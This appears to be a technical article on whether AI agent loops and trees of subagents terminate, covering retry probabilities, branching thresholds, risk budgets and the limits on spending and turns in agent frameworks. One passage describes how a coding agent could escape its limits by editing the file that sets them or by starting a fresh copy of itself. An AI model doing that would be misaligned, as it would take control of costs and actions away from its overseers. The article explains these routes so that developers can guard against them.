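Dantas and colleagues tested their result with 90,000 simulated runs, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. For each run, the program added four random waiting times drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without using a language model or verifier. All the runs together took about a tenth of a second of computing time. Every run finished, and the averages were within 0.6% of 4/δ. The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but it can't show whether real systems behave as the theorem assumes. Dantas and colleagues leave tests on real models to future work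 and acknowledge that a constant δ is an assumption.

The published success rates listed as typical values of δ range from 0.36 to 0.88 and are mostly shares of problems that a model solved on its first attempt. The formula holds only if a rate of 0.5, for example, means that every problem has an even chance of being solved on each attempt, but the same rate could mean that the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest.

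### When the chance of success changes

Suppose one task in twenty is impossible for the model, and each attempt at a stage of any other task succeeds with probability 0.5. Then 5% of runs never end, so the average number of attempts is infinite. After 16 attempts, about 6% of runs are still going, and five in six of those will never finish. The average progress among the runs still going shrinks toward zero, so no fixed ε satisfies the rule.

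Cuadron and Gupta's experiment shows how much real tasks vary in difficulty. Their 280 chains of requests came from the histories of real software projects, and each agent made eight separate attempts at each chain. On average, an attempt had a 51% chance of completing a chain. If every chain had that chance on every attempt, more than 99% would have been completed at least once in eight attempts, but only 71% were.

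Different models also failed on the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 16% of the chains and all ten completed another 16%. If the models failed independently, we would expect fewer than one chain in each group. Some requests may have been unclear, although the researchers had several models check them. Whether or not the requests were clear, a loop that retries until it succeeds could run indefinitely on the chains that every model failed.

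A retry after a failure is also less likely to succeed than the first attempt. The agents completed 66% to 84% of individual requests. When told only that verification had failed, they repaired a tenth to a third of their mistakes. When told which test had failed, they repaired a quarter to a half. A δ measured on first attempts would therefore be far too optimistic for later ones.

The chance of success also depends on the state of the code. Claude Opus 5 completed about 96% of requests when no earlier request in the chain had failed, but 61% when three or more had. A loop that leaves mistakes in place can therefore make its later steps harder.

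Older experiments found that success declined steadily over repeated attempts. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tested 18 models on short programming problems and fitted an exponential curve to the success of each debugging attempt. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts. If such a curve continued forever, the chances of stopping at each attempt would add up to a finite number, and some runs would never end. For example, if the chance of success starts at one half and halves with each attempt, 29% of runs never finish.

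Part of this decline comes from selection, since the easy problems are solved first, leaving harder ones for later attempts. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (2025) gives this explanation for a similar exponential decline. But selection can't be the whole cause, because Adnan and Kuhn found that clearing the conversation and starting again from the original problem restored some of the lost effectiveness. The record of failed attempts was therefore also making the models less effective. Reasoning models have a related problem when they restart an analysis and repeat the same mistake.

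Retries can also succeed more often than they would at a constant success rate. *CIPHER* (2026) describes a data analysis agent that sends failed code back for correction. On one benchmark, 59.7% of steps produced code that ran on the first attempt. If each retry had the same chance of success, 93.5% would have run within three attempts, but at least 99% did. An error message often contains what the model needs to fix the code. Success here meant only that the code ran, which is much easier than getting the right answer.

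A short series of failures doesn't show whether a task is impossible. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), a small Llama model made the same type of error three times on one problem and then solved it. On another problem, it made that type of error on all five attempts. The two cases would have looked much the same after three failures.

A task can also become impossible partway through a run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents using seven models from 2025. In hindsight, they identified each run's point of no return, the step after which they saw no correct recovery. Half the runs had passed it by about step 12, but half showed no visible sign of failure until around step 16. After passing it, the agents used more steps without getting any closer to success.

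### What no algorithm can decide

No tool can determine, for every agent program, whether it will end, even if the programs use no randomness. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 work, which showed that the halting problem is unsolvable.

Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program ends on a given input. We could then write a new program that takes the text of another program and uses the checker to determine whether that program ends when given its own text. The new program loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When given its own text, the new program would end if and only if it didn't end, which is a contradiction, so the checker can't exist.

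Random programs raise harder questions. The definitions show why:

- An ordinary program ends if there is a number of steps after which it has stopped. Anyone can confirm a yes by running it for long enough.
- A random program ends with probability one if, for every margin above zero, there is a number of steps after which the chance of still running is below that margin. Checking one margin says nothing about the smaller ones.
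- Its average length is finite if there is a number that the sum S(0) + S(1) + … + S(n) never exceeds, for every n.

Logicians classify such questions by how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in them. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* proves that the second and third questions are among the hardest with two alternating parts, while the halting problem has only one. Asking about every possible input adds a third part to the question about averages but doesn't make almost-sure termination harder.

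Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana prove that when a scheduler makes the least helpful choices, the question of whether the average number of steps is finite is too hard to fit anywhere in this classification. Their example is a game against the Hydra, the monster that grows new heads. In a simpler version, the scheduler can expand the task any number of times before the work begins. Each expansion ends the run with probability one half and otherwise multiplies the work by four. After n expansions, the run is still going with probability 1/2ⁿ and, if so, has 4ⁿ steps left, which adds 2ⁿ steps to the average.

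This average is finite for every n, but the scheduler can choose an arbitrarily large n, so no number is high enough to be the starting value of a ranking supermartingale. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana instead use transfinite ordinals, which continue past all the whole numbers. Any decreasing sequence of them still ends after finitely many steps.

### Proofs for particular loops

Ranking supermartingales are a sound and complete way to prove that a random program without a scheduler has a finite average length (Winkler and Kovács, 2025, *Positive Almost-Sure Termination of Polynomial Random Walks*). Sound means that everything the method proves is true, and complete means that a ranking supermartingale exists for every such program whose average length is finite, though it may be very hard to find.

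Winkler and Kovács give a short loop for which they know of no ranking supermartingale. A number s starts at zero. On pass n, the loop adds either 3 − n or n + 5 to s, with equal probability, and it ends when s is negative. On average, s rises by 4 per pass, away from the exit. But the swings grow with n, and they take s below zero soon enough that the average number of passes is finite. They prove this by bounding how far s can stray.

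Almost-sure termination needs a different rule, because the average number of steps may be infinite. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) gives the first sound and relatively complete one, settling a question that had been open for 40 years. The rule is only relatively complete because it relies on a separate way to establish facts of arithmetic. It requires one function that never rises on average and another that shows that every reachable state has some finite path to the end. Further conditions ensure that a run can't stay forever in a region where the first function is bounded.

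For the agent that is equally likely to fix or break a test, the number of failing tests serves as both functions, since it doesn't rise on average and the agent could always fix every remaining test in a row. While fewer than 1,000 tests are failing, the chance of such a streak is never below (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the count must eventually reach either zero or 1,000. Because the count starts at 10 and doesn't rise on average, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 1,000, and the run therefore ends with a probability of at least 99%. Replacing 1,000 with a million raises this to 99.999%. Higher limits bring it as close to one as desired, so the run ends with probability one.

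The undecidability results mean that no algorithm can always find such functions, but a developer can still write a loop that comes with a proof. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. A developer needs a proof for only one program, and can design that program to make the proof easy.

For the agent with 10 failing tests, the program could allow five attempts per test before moving to the next, and undo any edit that breaks another test. The number of attempts left starts at 50 and falls by one each round, so the loop ends within 50 rounds, provided each model call and test run ends. The proof doesn't depend on δ, and it holds even if the model can't fix a single test. Proving that the loop ends is much harder if it continues until every test passes, because the proof would have to show that the model can fix them all.

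## Agents that start other agents

A program can limit every agent to 50 turns and still run forever if the agents can start other agents. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes delegation in Codex, where the main agent starts a subagent by sending it a message that describes a job. The subagent works on the same files but keeps its own history, and reports back when it finishes. If subagents can delegate too, the run becomes a growing tree of agents.

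Branching process theory gives the conditions under which a tree of agents stops growing. The whole run ends only if the tree stops growing and every agent in it stops.

### Refusing most requests may not be enough

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) gives a simple model in which each agent makes b requests to start another agent, and the surrounding program grants each request independently with probability p. Each agent therefore starts bp others on average, and the population can grow forever only if bp is above 1. The critical approval rate is 1/b, or one request in eight for agents that make eight requests each.

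Below the threshold, the average number of agents, N, satisfies the same kind of equation as the average number of expansions in the one-symbol grammar. If each agent starts 0.9 others on average, N = 1 + 0.9N, so N is 10.

The table covers agents that make eight requests each. Takashita's simulations counted a population as growing without limit once it reached 100,000 agents.

| Requests refused | Mean offspring | Average number of agents | Chance of unlimited growth | Simulated |
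|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93.75% | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 88.75% | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 87.5% | 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| 86.25% | 1.1 | infinite | 20% | 21% |
| 81.25% | 1.5 | infinite | 64% | 65% |
| 62.5% | 3 | infinite | 97% | 97% |

When a program refuses 86% of requests to start new agents, one run in five can still grow without limit. Refusing another 2.5 percentage points reduces the average to ten agents per run.

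A few trial runs may not show whether a system is above or below the threshold. At a mean of 1.1, the runs that die out contain about 10.6 agents on average, almost the same as at 0.9. A developer who tries the system three times has about an even chance of seeing only runs that die out.

Takashita concludes that denying requests is unnecessary below the threshold and insufficient above it. The first claim is misleading, since agents that make eight requests each stay below the threshold only because the program denies more than seven in eight requests.

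The threshold approval rate also falls if agents ask again after a refusal. Suppose each agent wants to delegate eight subtasks and the program grants 10% of requests. With one request per subtask, the mean offspring is 0.8, which is safe. If an agent may make up to three requests for each subtask, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The mean then rises to about 2.2, and the population can grow without limit even though the program still grants only 10% of requests.

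### A planner and its workers

Agents often have different roles, and the average number of successors then depends on the role. Suppose a planner starts 0.5 other planners and 3 workers on average, while a worker starts 0.2 planners and no workers. The mean matrix is:

| | Planners started | Workers started |
|---|---|---|
| By a planner | 0.5 | 3 |
| By a worker | 0.2 | 0 |

On average, each planner starts 0.5 planners and three workers. Workers start no other workers, but the three together start another 0.6 planners. Each planner therefore leads to 1.1 new planners, so the system can grow forever even though neither role directly replaces itself.

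The spectral radius, the larger solution of λ² − 0.5λ − 0.6 = 0, is about 1.06, which confirms this. It is lower than 1.1 because the route through a worker takes two generations. If the numbers of successors follow Poisson distributions, the usual model for counts of independent events, about 16% of systems that start with one planner never die out.

If each worker starts 0.1 planners on average, the radius falls to about 0.85 and extinction is certain. *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (2026) gives the exact formula for the average size of such a population, which uses the same kind of matrix inverse as the earlier formulas for Markov chains. With two roles, we can calculate the average size without the matrix. The average number of planners P satisfies P = 1 + 0.8P, so there are on average 5 planners and 15 workers, or 20 agents in total.

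| Planners started per worker | Spectral radius | Average number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 20 |
| 0.15 | 0.97 | 80 |
| 0.16 | 0.99 | 200 |
| 0.20 | 1.06 | infinite |

The threshold is one planner for every six workers. Near this threshold, a small increase from 0.15 to 0.16 planners per worker more than doubles the average population. A developer can avoid this sensitivity by not letting workers start planners, which breaks the cycle between the two roles.

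### What a depth limit leaves open

Many programs limit how deeply agents can nest. The first agent has depth 0, the agents it starts have depth 1, and so on. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, reports that Codex enforces its limit by disabling the tool for starting subagents when an agent is at the maximum depth.

Such a limit prevents endless nesting but may still allow a very large number of agents. If every agent starts eight others down to depth five, the total is 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 + 4,096 + 32,768 = 37,449 agents. At 50 cents each, they would cost nearly $19,000.

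| Agents started by each agent | Total at depth limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 | Limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 3,906 |
| 8 | 9 | 73 | 585 | 37,449 |

These totals also assume a limit on how many agents each agent can start over its whole run. Programs often limit only how many can be active at once, which is much weaker because a parent can start another subagent whenever one finishes. An agent stuck in a loop could therefore start subagents forever without going past depth one.

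Default limits on starting agents vary widely. OpenAI's *Subagents* guide for Codex gives a default maximum depth of 1 and at most six open agent threads. It warns that a higher depth can turn broad instructions to delegate into repeated fan-out, and that the cap on open threads doesn't remove this risk. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent, gives a default depth of 5. Each agent can have at most five active children by default, so the two settings together would allow 3,906 agents at once, including the first. Separate limits on how many agents can execute at the same time slow the tree down but don't limit its eventual size.

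### When agents don't act independently

The simple model assumes that every agent has the same chance of delegating, regardless of its depth or what other agents do. Real delegation can be safer because subtasks may shrink. Suppose the first agent starts three others on average, each of those starts 1.5, and the mean keeps halving with depth. The expected numbers of agents at successive depths are 1, 3, 4.5, 3.4, 1.3 and 0.2, then fall rapidly toward zero. The average total is about 13 agents, even though the first two generations are well above the threshold.

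If the program can measure the size of a task as a whole number, it can guarantee that every branch of the tree ends by requiring each subagent's task to be smaller than its parent's. For example, it could give the first agent 64 files to review and have each agent with more than one file split them equally between two subagents. The number of files is a ranking function along every branch, and the tree contains exactly 127 agents. A task described in ordinary language has no such measure. A subagent asked to "check the login code" may decide that this requires a review of the whole application, which is larger than its parent's task.

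Agents can also depend on one another in ways that make growth more likely. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) points out that several branches can fail together if they share a model or tools. Suppose each agent starts 0.8 others on average in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth a broken tool makes all the agents delegate more, raising the mean to 2. With eight requests per agent, about 85% of the runs with the broken tool would grow forever, or 8.5% of all runs, even though the mean over all runs is only 0.92.

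A shared fault can keep a run from ending without increasing the number of agents. Suppose every agent that finds the tool broken starts one new agent to do the same job, then exits. Each agent has exactly one successor, which is the exception to the rule that critical processes end. A depth limit would stop this chain, but a limit on concurrent agents would not, because only one or two are active at a time.

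Some forms of dependence reduce the risk without changing the threshold. If the program grants or refuses all eight of an agent's requests together, with the same 13.75% chance of approval, each agent still starts 1.1 others on average. But the chance of unlimited growth falls from 20% to 2.7%, largely because 86% of runs never get past the first agent.

### How much deployed agents delegate

So far, measurements show very little nesting. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions that contained at least one tool call. Only 563 (7.8%) started a subagent, and no subagent started another. Of the rounds that started subagents, about three quarters started exactly one, and the average was 1.49.

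The subagents in these sessions started no subagents of their own, so their mean offspring in branching terms was zero, as far below the threshold as possible. But the settings may have prevented nesting, as Codex's default depth limit does, so we can't tell from the data how often subagents would delegate if they could.

He also tested whether agents delegate to relieve a full context window. Doubling the amount of text from tool results lowered, by about 3%, the odds that an agent would delegate for the first time in that round. Delegation mostly happened early and became less likely as a session went on. This fits poorly with a model in which agents keep making the same number of requests throughout a run, although He notes that differences between kinds of sessions could produce part of the decline.

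Agents delegate far more when a user turns on features designed for delegation. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks, with these features on and off. With them on, the agents created an average of 6.7 subagents on easy tasks and 15.8 on hard ones. Claude Code had the highest average, 134 subagents per task, on the hard tasks in LoopsBench, a benchmark of long software projects.

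On those tasks, Claude Code had about 25 subagents active at its peak, on average. It started new groups of subagents at successive stages of the work, so the total was about five times the peak. A cap on simultaneous agents can therefore be a poor guide to the total.

Claude Code completed 21% of the LoopsBench tasks with subagents and 7% without them. But on short tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which require one repair to existing code, its success rate fell from 83% to 59% with subagents. Across all the tasks, the three agents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens with the features on, and none was faster on average.

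Li and colleagues also read through the runs that had subagents and recorded 804 problems, which fell into 28 failure patterns. The most common pattern, with 154 problems, was "Fan-out Budget Exhaustion", in which delegation left too few resources for critical work.

A parent agent can fail even when its tree of subagents is small. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the parent divided the remaining commands among 20 subagents and waited for all of them to return. It assumed they could take up to two hours. Two finished before the overall deadline stopped the other 18 and the parent, so the parent never got to combine and check the work. The program still built, but it passed only 92 of 440 tests. Without the deadline, a single subagent that never returned could have kept the parent waiting indefinitely.

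*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found 450 subagent definitions in 131 code repositories, most of which defined only one or two. Each definition describes a role that any number of agents could fill, so a real mean matrix may be small even if the population is large. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. People run these agents side by side, so they aren't evidence of recursive delegation.

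Runaway delegation seems to happen occasionally. Daniel Vaughan's *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a public bug report about Codex in which 248 sessions started over two days and used up a weekly token allowance roughly 20 to 50 times as fast as a single agent would have.

### Creating agents and granting them authority

A coding agent repairing a live service might start a dozen subagents to diagnose the fault and draft repairs in disposable copies of the code. These subagents cost money but can't damage the service unless one of them gets permission to deploy its repair. Wang therefore distinguishes between creating an agent in a sandbox, where external controls prevent it from causing a specified harm, and giving it the authority to take an action that could cause it.

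Only agents with authority count toward the authority reproduction number. Suppose each of them creates m sandboxed agents on average, and each of those receives authority with probability s. The authority reproduction number is

R = m × s

An agent with authority can start three others on average and still keep R below 1, provided fewer than a third of them receive authority. The agents that can do damage then die out, even if there are many sandboxed agents.

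Codex subagents, however, inherit the parent's sandbox policy and any changes the user made to approvals during the session, according to OpenAI. If the parent can take a dangerous action without asking for approval, every subagent can too by default. The probability s is then 1, and the authority reproduction number equals the mean number of offspring. A developer can avoid this by restricting particular subagents, for example to read-only access.

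Wang works out what happens if each agent with authority independently has a small probability r of causing the specified harm. The chance that at least one agent causes it depends on R in three ways:

- If R is below 1, the chance is about r/(1 − R). There are 1/(1 − R) agents with authority on average, and each adds about r to the risk.
- If R equals 1, the chance is about √(2r/β), where β measures the spread in the number of successors. The population always dies out, but very large populations are common enough to make the risk much higher than r.
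- If R is above 1, the chance never falls below the probability that the population grows forever. A population that never dies out contains infinitely many agents that could cause the harm, so one of them eventually will, however careful each is.

The table shows the chance of harm when the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, for which β is 1 at the threshold.

| R | Each agent's risk is 0.5% | Each agent's risk is 0.001% |
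|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

Making each agent 500 times safer makes the first system about 500 times safer, the second about 20 times safer and the third hardly any safer. In the third system, giving authority to fewer agents would be far more useful.

The result for R above 1 requires an unlimited population. With a limit on depth or on the total number of agents, the chance of harm goes to zero as r does. A shared defect can create a separate minimum risk that these limits don't remove. If there is a 1% chance that the common model or tools have a defect that is certain to cause the harm, the total risk is at least 1%, however rare the agents' independent errors are.

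### A shared risk budget

Wang also proves a bound that doesn't require independent agents or an R below 1. The whole tree shares a risk budget δ, the highest acceptable probability of the specified harm. Before the program grants authority for an action, it goes through these steps:

1. It checks fixed rules, such as which destinations the agent may send data to. It refuses the request or asks a person to narrow it if the request breaks one.
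2. It obtains an upper limit on the probability that the action will cause the harm, given everything known so far.
3. It refuses the request, or asks for a narrower one, if this limit is more than the remaining budget.
4. Otherwise, it subtracts the limit from the budget and authorises the action once. A retry needs a new check and a new deduction.

The total probability of harm is then at most δ, whatever the shape of the tree. This is because the chance of at least one harmful event can't exceed the sum of the events' separate chances, even if the events depend on one another. Each action's chance of harm is at most the amount deducted for it, and the deductions never add up to more than δ.

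For example, a budget of 5% allows five actions with limits of 1% each, whether one agent requests all five or five agents out of a thousand request one each. A parent can pass part of the budget to its children but can't copy it.

It is hard to find limits that remain correct after the parent has chosen which agents should act. Suppose half the candidate actions carry no risk and the other half carry a 2% risk. A monitor that reports 1% for every candidate is right on average. But if the parent tends to delegate the difficult cases, it may select only the risky half. Five such actions would use up a 5% budget according to the monitor, although their combined risk could be nearly 10%. The theorem assumes the limits are correct, and Wang acknowledges that it doesn't show how to obtain them.

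Charging the risk budget for authority rather than for creating an agent also lets a parent consider more candidates. Wang simulated 200,000 cases in which a parent chose the candidate that looked best from several, with a risk budget of 5% and a charge of 1%. If the program charged for each candidate when it was created, the parent could create only five. If it charged only for the one that acted, the best number was 14, and the average value of the result was 5.75% higher after subtracting a small penalty for each candidate. The size of this gain depends on the assumed charge and penalty and on how well the parent can recognise good candidates.

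All of Wang's evidence is synthetic. Wang tested no language models or deployed agents, so the study doesn't estimate how often real agents cause harm or how accurately a monitor could assess them.

A risk budget also doesn't guarantee that a run ends. Successive actions could use 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, so infinitely many would fit within a budget of 5%. The budget doesn't restrict sandboxed agents either, whose actions don't count against it. If each of them starts more than one other on average, they can use computing time without limit while the risk of the specified harm stays below δ. Wang therefore calls for separate limits on computing and on the number of agents running at once.

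## Limits that bound a run whatever the model does

A program can end an agent's run without knowing anything about the model. It counts something, such as turns or dollars, and refuses to continue once the count reaches a maximum. Such a limit is a hard bound if it meets four conditions:

1. It covers the whole repeated path.
2. The program checks it before every step, and no single step can go on forever.
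3. The agent can't raise the limit or reset the count.
4. Reaching the limit ends the run.

The remaining allowance is then a ranking function, so the run ends however the model behaves.

A coding agent with terminal access may break the third condition. It could edit the file that sets its limit, or start another copy of itself with a new counter. It may start a copy without intending to escape control, because that looks like a sensible way to finish the work. The counter should therefore run in a process that the agent can't change, and every request to start an agent should go through that process.

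Ordinary code can also reset a count. In the agent framework Strands Agents, turn and token counts restart each time a program invokes the agent, according to *strands.types.agent*. If an outer program invokes an agent 100 times, with a limit of 20 turns each time, the agent can take 2,000 turns in total.

### What each kind of limit misses

| Limit on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Turns | A tool never returns, or each turn costs more than the last |
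| Tokens | A tool never returns, or charges a fee for each use |
| Time | The agent spends a great deal very quickly |
| Money | The agent repeats free actions, such as opening support tickets |
| Total agents | One agent loops forever |

A turn limit cannot stop a run if a turn never finishes, for example because a test command is waiting for a keypress. The run also needs a time limit enforced outside the loop, because a loop that checks the time only before each model call will never reach the next check if a tool hangs. A separate process can end the run at a fixed time even if the agent's program has frozen.

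Time limits on single steps also help, but many steps can still add up to a long run. If a run has 50 turns, and each allows 5 minutes for the model call and 10 minutes for tools, it can take 12.5 hours. Limits on tokens per output have the same weakness. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that chained tool calls could raise the cost of a query by up to 658 times even though each output had a token limit.

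A run can often overshoot its total token limit, because the program learns how many tokens a call used only after the call returns. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an agent that had used 56,000 tokens by the time the program enforced its limit of 40,000. Capping the size of each call bounds the overshoot. With a limit of 1 million tokens and calls of at most 200,000, a run stays below 1.2 million. But if ten agents share the limit and call the model at the same moment, the total could approach 3 million.

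Limits on turns or calls are poor substitutes for a spending limit. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, ran a retry loop with a spending cap of about half a cent. Step and turn limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen let spending reach as much as 1,395% of the cap, because they counted calls regardless of cost. Two tools that tracked dollars did better, but they checked the total after each call, so they allowed one call too many. A program that set aside each call's maximum cost before making the call never exceeded the cap.

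### How nested limits multiply

Many programs have limits at several levels. Suppose an outer loop allows 10 rounds of review, each round allows the agent 20 turns, and each turn allows 3 tries at the model call. The run can then make

10 × 20 × 3 = 600 model calls.

These numbers multiply, so a small change to one can add many calls. If the library that sends the requests also makes up to three attempts at each one, the maximum rises to 1,800. Raising the number of tries from 3 to 5 adds 400 calls to the original maximum.

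The worst case may not be rare. A permanent fault can make every try fail, and if each level starts again whenever the level below it fails, the run uses every try allowed at every level. If the third failed try ended the whole run instead, the same fault would lead to only three calls.

A single counter for the whole run prevents the limits of nested loops from multiplying. The program increments it in the one place that sends requests to the model, so it counts every call, whichever loop made it. With a shared limit of 200, the run makes at most 200 calls, even if someone adds another loop. The inner limits can stay, because they prevent one difficult turn from using all 200 calls.

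### One budget that agents divide

When agents start other agents, each needs a limit, but copying the parent's limit is dangerous. Suppose the first agent has a budget of $10 and starts eight agents, each of which starts eight more. If every agent gets its own $10, the 73 agents can spend $730.

Ye and Tan require instead that the children's budgets add up to no more than the parent's. A parent with $10 might keep $1 and give three children $3 each. Those children can divide their shares further, but the whole tree can't spend more than $10, however many agents it contains. Ye and Tan suggest keeping a reserve of 10% to 15% for coordination and unexpected costs. Agents that finish under budget return the rest for others to spend.

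*Agent libOS* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which the program counts each agent's resource use toward the totals for that agent and all its ancestors, so a child's use always counts toward the first agent's limit.

Either method can fail if two agents use the budget at the same time. If $1 remains and each agent is about to make an 80-cent call, both can read the balance, find that the call fits, and make it, spending $1.60 in total. To prevent this, the program has to check the balance and subtract the cost in one operation that nothing can interrupt.

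Khan collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from 21 open-source projects. Several of the reports involved this kind of error, which Khan reproduced. All 30 test runs overspent without protection. Khan's remedy uses Rust, whose compiler can ensure that a program uses a value at most once. Splitting a budget consumes the original, so code that tries to spend the same money again doesn't compile. None of the 30 runs overspent with either this method or a correctly written Python counter, but the Rust version doesn't rely on the programmer remembering to protect the counter.

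To keep spending under a strict cap, the program makes a reservation for each call:

1. It estimates the most the call could cost.
2. It subtracts that amount from the budget, or refuses the call if too little remains.
3. It makes the call.
4. It returns the difference between the estimate and the actual cost.

The estimate has to be high to be safe. Khan's default method set aside four to six times the actual cost. At five times, a 20-cent call needs a $1 reservation, so a single agent with a $10 budget has to stop when less than $1 remains. Ten simultaneous calls would reserve the whole budget, although together they cost only $2. Better estimates reduce this waste, but the most accurate method Khan tested added about a second to each call.

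A money budget also limits the number of paid calls, unlike a risk budget, which an agent can use up in ever smaller amounts. Khan's program counts money in thousandths of a cent, so $5 pays for at most 500,000 calls that each cost something. If every call costs at least a cent, the limit is 500. Free calls don't reduce the budget, so they need a separate limit.

The cap's reliability depends on the cost estimates. Khan excludes reasoning models from the guarantee because providers may charge for hidden reasoning tokens beyond the output limit the program requested. The guarantee also fails if the provider raises its prices during a run or underreports usage.

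### Current framework settings

Agent frameworks differ in what they count and what happens when a run reaches the limit.

| Framework | What the limit counts | Default limit | When a run reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns per run | 10 | Error or prepared reply |
| LangChain | Model calls per run or conversation | None | The run ends |
| LangChain | Tool calls per run or conversation | None | Further calls fail, but the run continues |
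| LangGraph | Steps in the workflow | Yes, adjustable | Error |
| Strands Agents | Turns or tokens per invocation | None | The run ends |

OpenAI's *Runner* reference page shows that a default turn limit applies if the developer doesn't set one. Tessl, a site that hosts software documentation, lists the default as 10 for version 0.6.0. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the same loop continues when one agent hands the work to another, so a handoff doesn't reset the turn count. Tools can have their own timeouts.

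In LangChain, developers have to add the limits themselves. *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* can count model calls across several runs of the same conversation, so a new run doesn't reset the count. The limit on tool calls is weaker. LangChain gives its default response as "continue", which blocks the extra tool calls but lets the run go on, according to *ToolCallLimitMiddleware*, Supermodel Tools' copy of the source code. A model that keeps requesting a blocked tool could therefore keep the loop running. Developers can prevent this by changing the response or adding a limit on model calls.

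LangGraph's limit counts steps of its scheduler, the part of the program that decides what to execute next. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had stayed within a limit of 50. pawel-twardziak explained that each model call takes one step, and so does each group of tool calls that run in parallel. The run had used only about 34 steps.

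A basic agent needs two steps per turn, one for the model and one for the tools, so a limit of 50 steps allows 25 turns. If a developer adds one piece of code that runs before each model call and another that runs after it, each turn takes four steps and the same limit allows only 12 turns. The forum's advice is to set limits on model and tool calls to suit the task, and to set the step limit five to ten times higher than the run should need, to protect against faults.

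LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* notes that a run that hits the step limit often contains an infinite loop, but a complex workflow may also need more steps than the default allows. A developer should find out which applies before raising the limit, since a higher limit only lets an accidental loop run for more steps.

According to Hou and colleagues, AutoGen has a setting called max_turns and CrewAI has one called max_iter. AutoGen can also end a chat when a message passes a test the developer wrote. This test isn't a hard bound if it depends on what a model writes.

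In January 2026, Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. All eight had iteration limits and timeouts, but none had built-in cost budgets or rules for dividing a budget among agents.

### Spending limits outside the program

Model providers can enforce some limits themselves, so a fault in the agent's program can't bypass them. Khan mentions that Amazon's Bedrock service can cut off access when a session passes its budget. The cutoff doesn't provide separate budgets for agents within a session, and it can't limit spending with other providers. OpenAI also enforces its cap on output length on its own servers, but the cap covers only one call.

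A prepaid balance can also be a hard limit, provided it doesn't refill automatically. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, found that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him $1,000. He had set up his account to charge his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out.

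Many of Jenkins's employees need approval to exceed their spending limits, but he had no limit. He attributes the waste partly to the agent's mistakes and partly to his own habit of chatting with it and encouraging ideas he later rejected, so the weekend was not simply a runaway loop. But the automatic refill would have kept paying for one, because using up the balance triggered the next payment.

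Under the employees' arrangement, spending stops until a person decides whether to allow more. An alert or a dashboard doesn't stop spending if nobody is looking. At the rate of the accounting agent that spent about $50,000 in an hour, $1,000 would last a little over a minute.

### Choosing the size of a limit

A limit that is too low cuts off useful work, and one that is too high wastes money on runs that will never finish. If a finished task is worth V dollars and another turn costs c, allowing that turn is worthwhile when

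h × V > c,

where h is the chance that a run still going at that point will finish the task on that turn. As long as this chance only falls over time, the best limit is the last turn that meets the condition.

For example, suppose 5% of tasks are impossible and the agent finishes each of the others with probability 0.1 per turn. A finished task is worth $20 and a turn costs 20 cents, so another turn is worth taking as long as h, the chance that it finishes the task, is above 1%. h starts at 9.5% and falls as impossible tasks make up a growing share of the unfinished runs, reaching 1% after about 49 turns.

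| Turn limit | Possible tasks cut off | Average turns per run | Average value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 6.7 | $11.04 |
| 20 | 12% | 9.3 | $14.82 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 12.0 | $16.51 |
| 100 | practically none | 14.5 | $16.10 |
| 500 | practically none | 34.5 | $12.10 |

Doubling the limit from 50 to 100 costs 41 cents per run, while halving it to 25 costs 89 cents, so a developer of this agent who is unsure should choose the higher limit. This would change if later turns cost more because the history grows, or if a stuck agent could damage something.

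Developers can use records of past runs instead of assumed probabilities. If a developer sets the limit at the length of the longest of 100 successful runs, the next successful run from the same mix of tasks has at most a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding it, because each of the 101 runs is equally likely to be the longest. This holds for any distribution of run lengths, but not after a change to the model, the tools or the kind of task.

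Old limits can distort these records. If the program used to stop every run at 30 turns, no successful run in the records will be longer than that, even if some tasks needed more turns. The developer can correct for this by giving a small random sample of runs a much higher limit.

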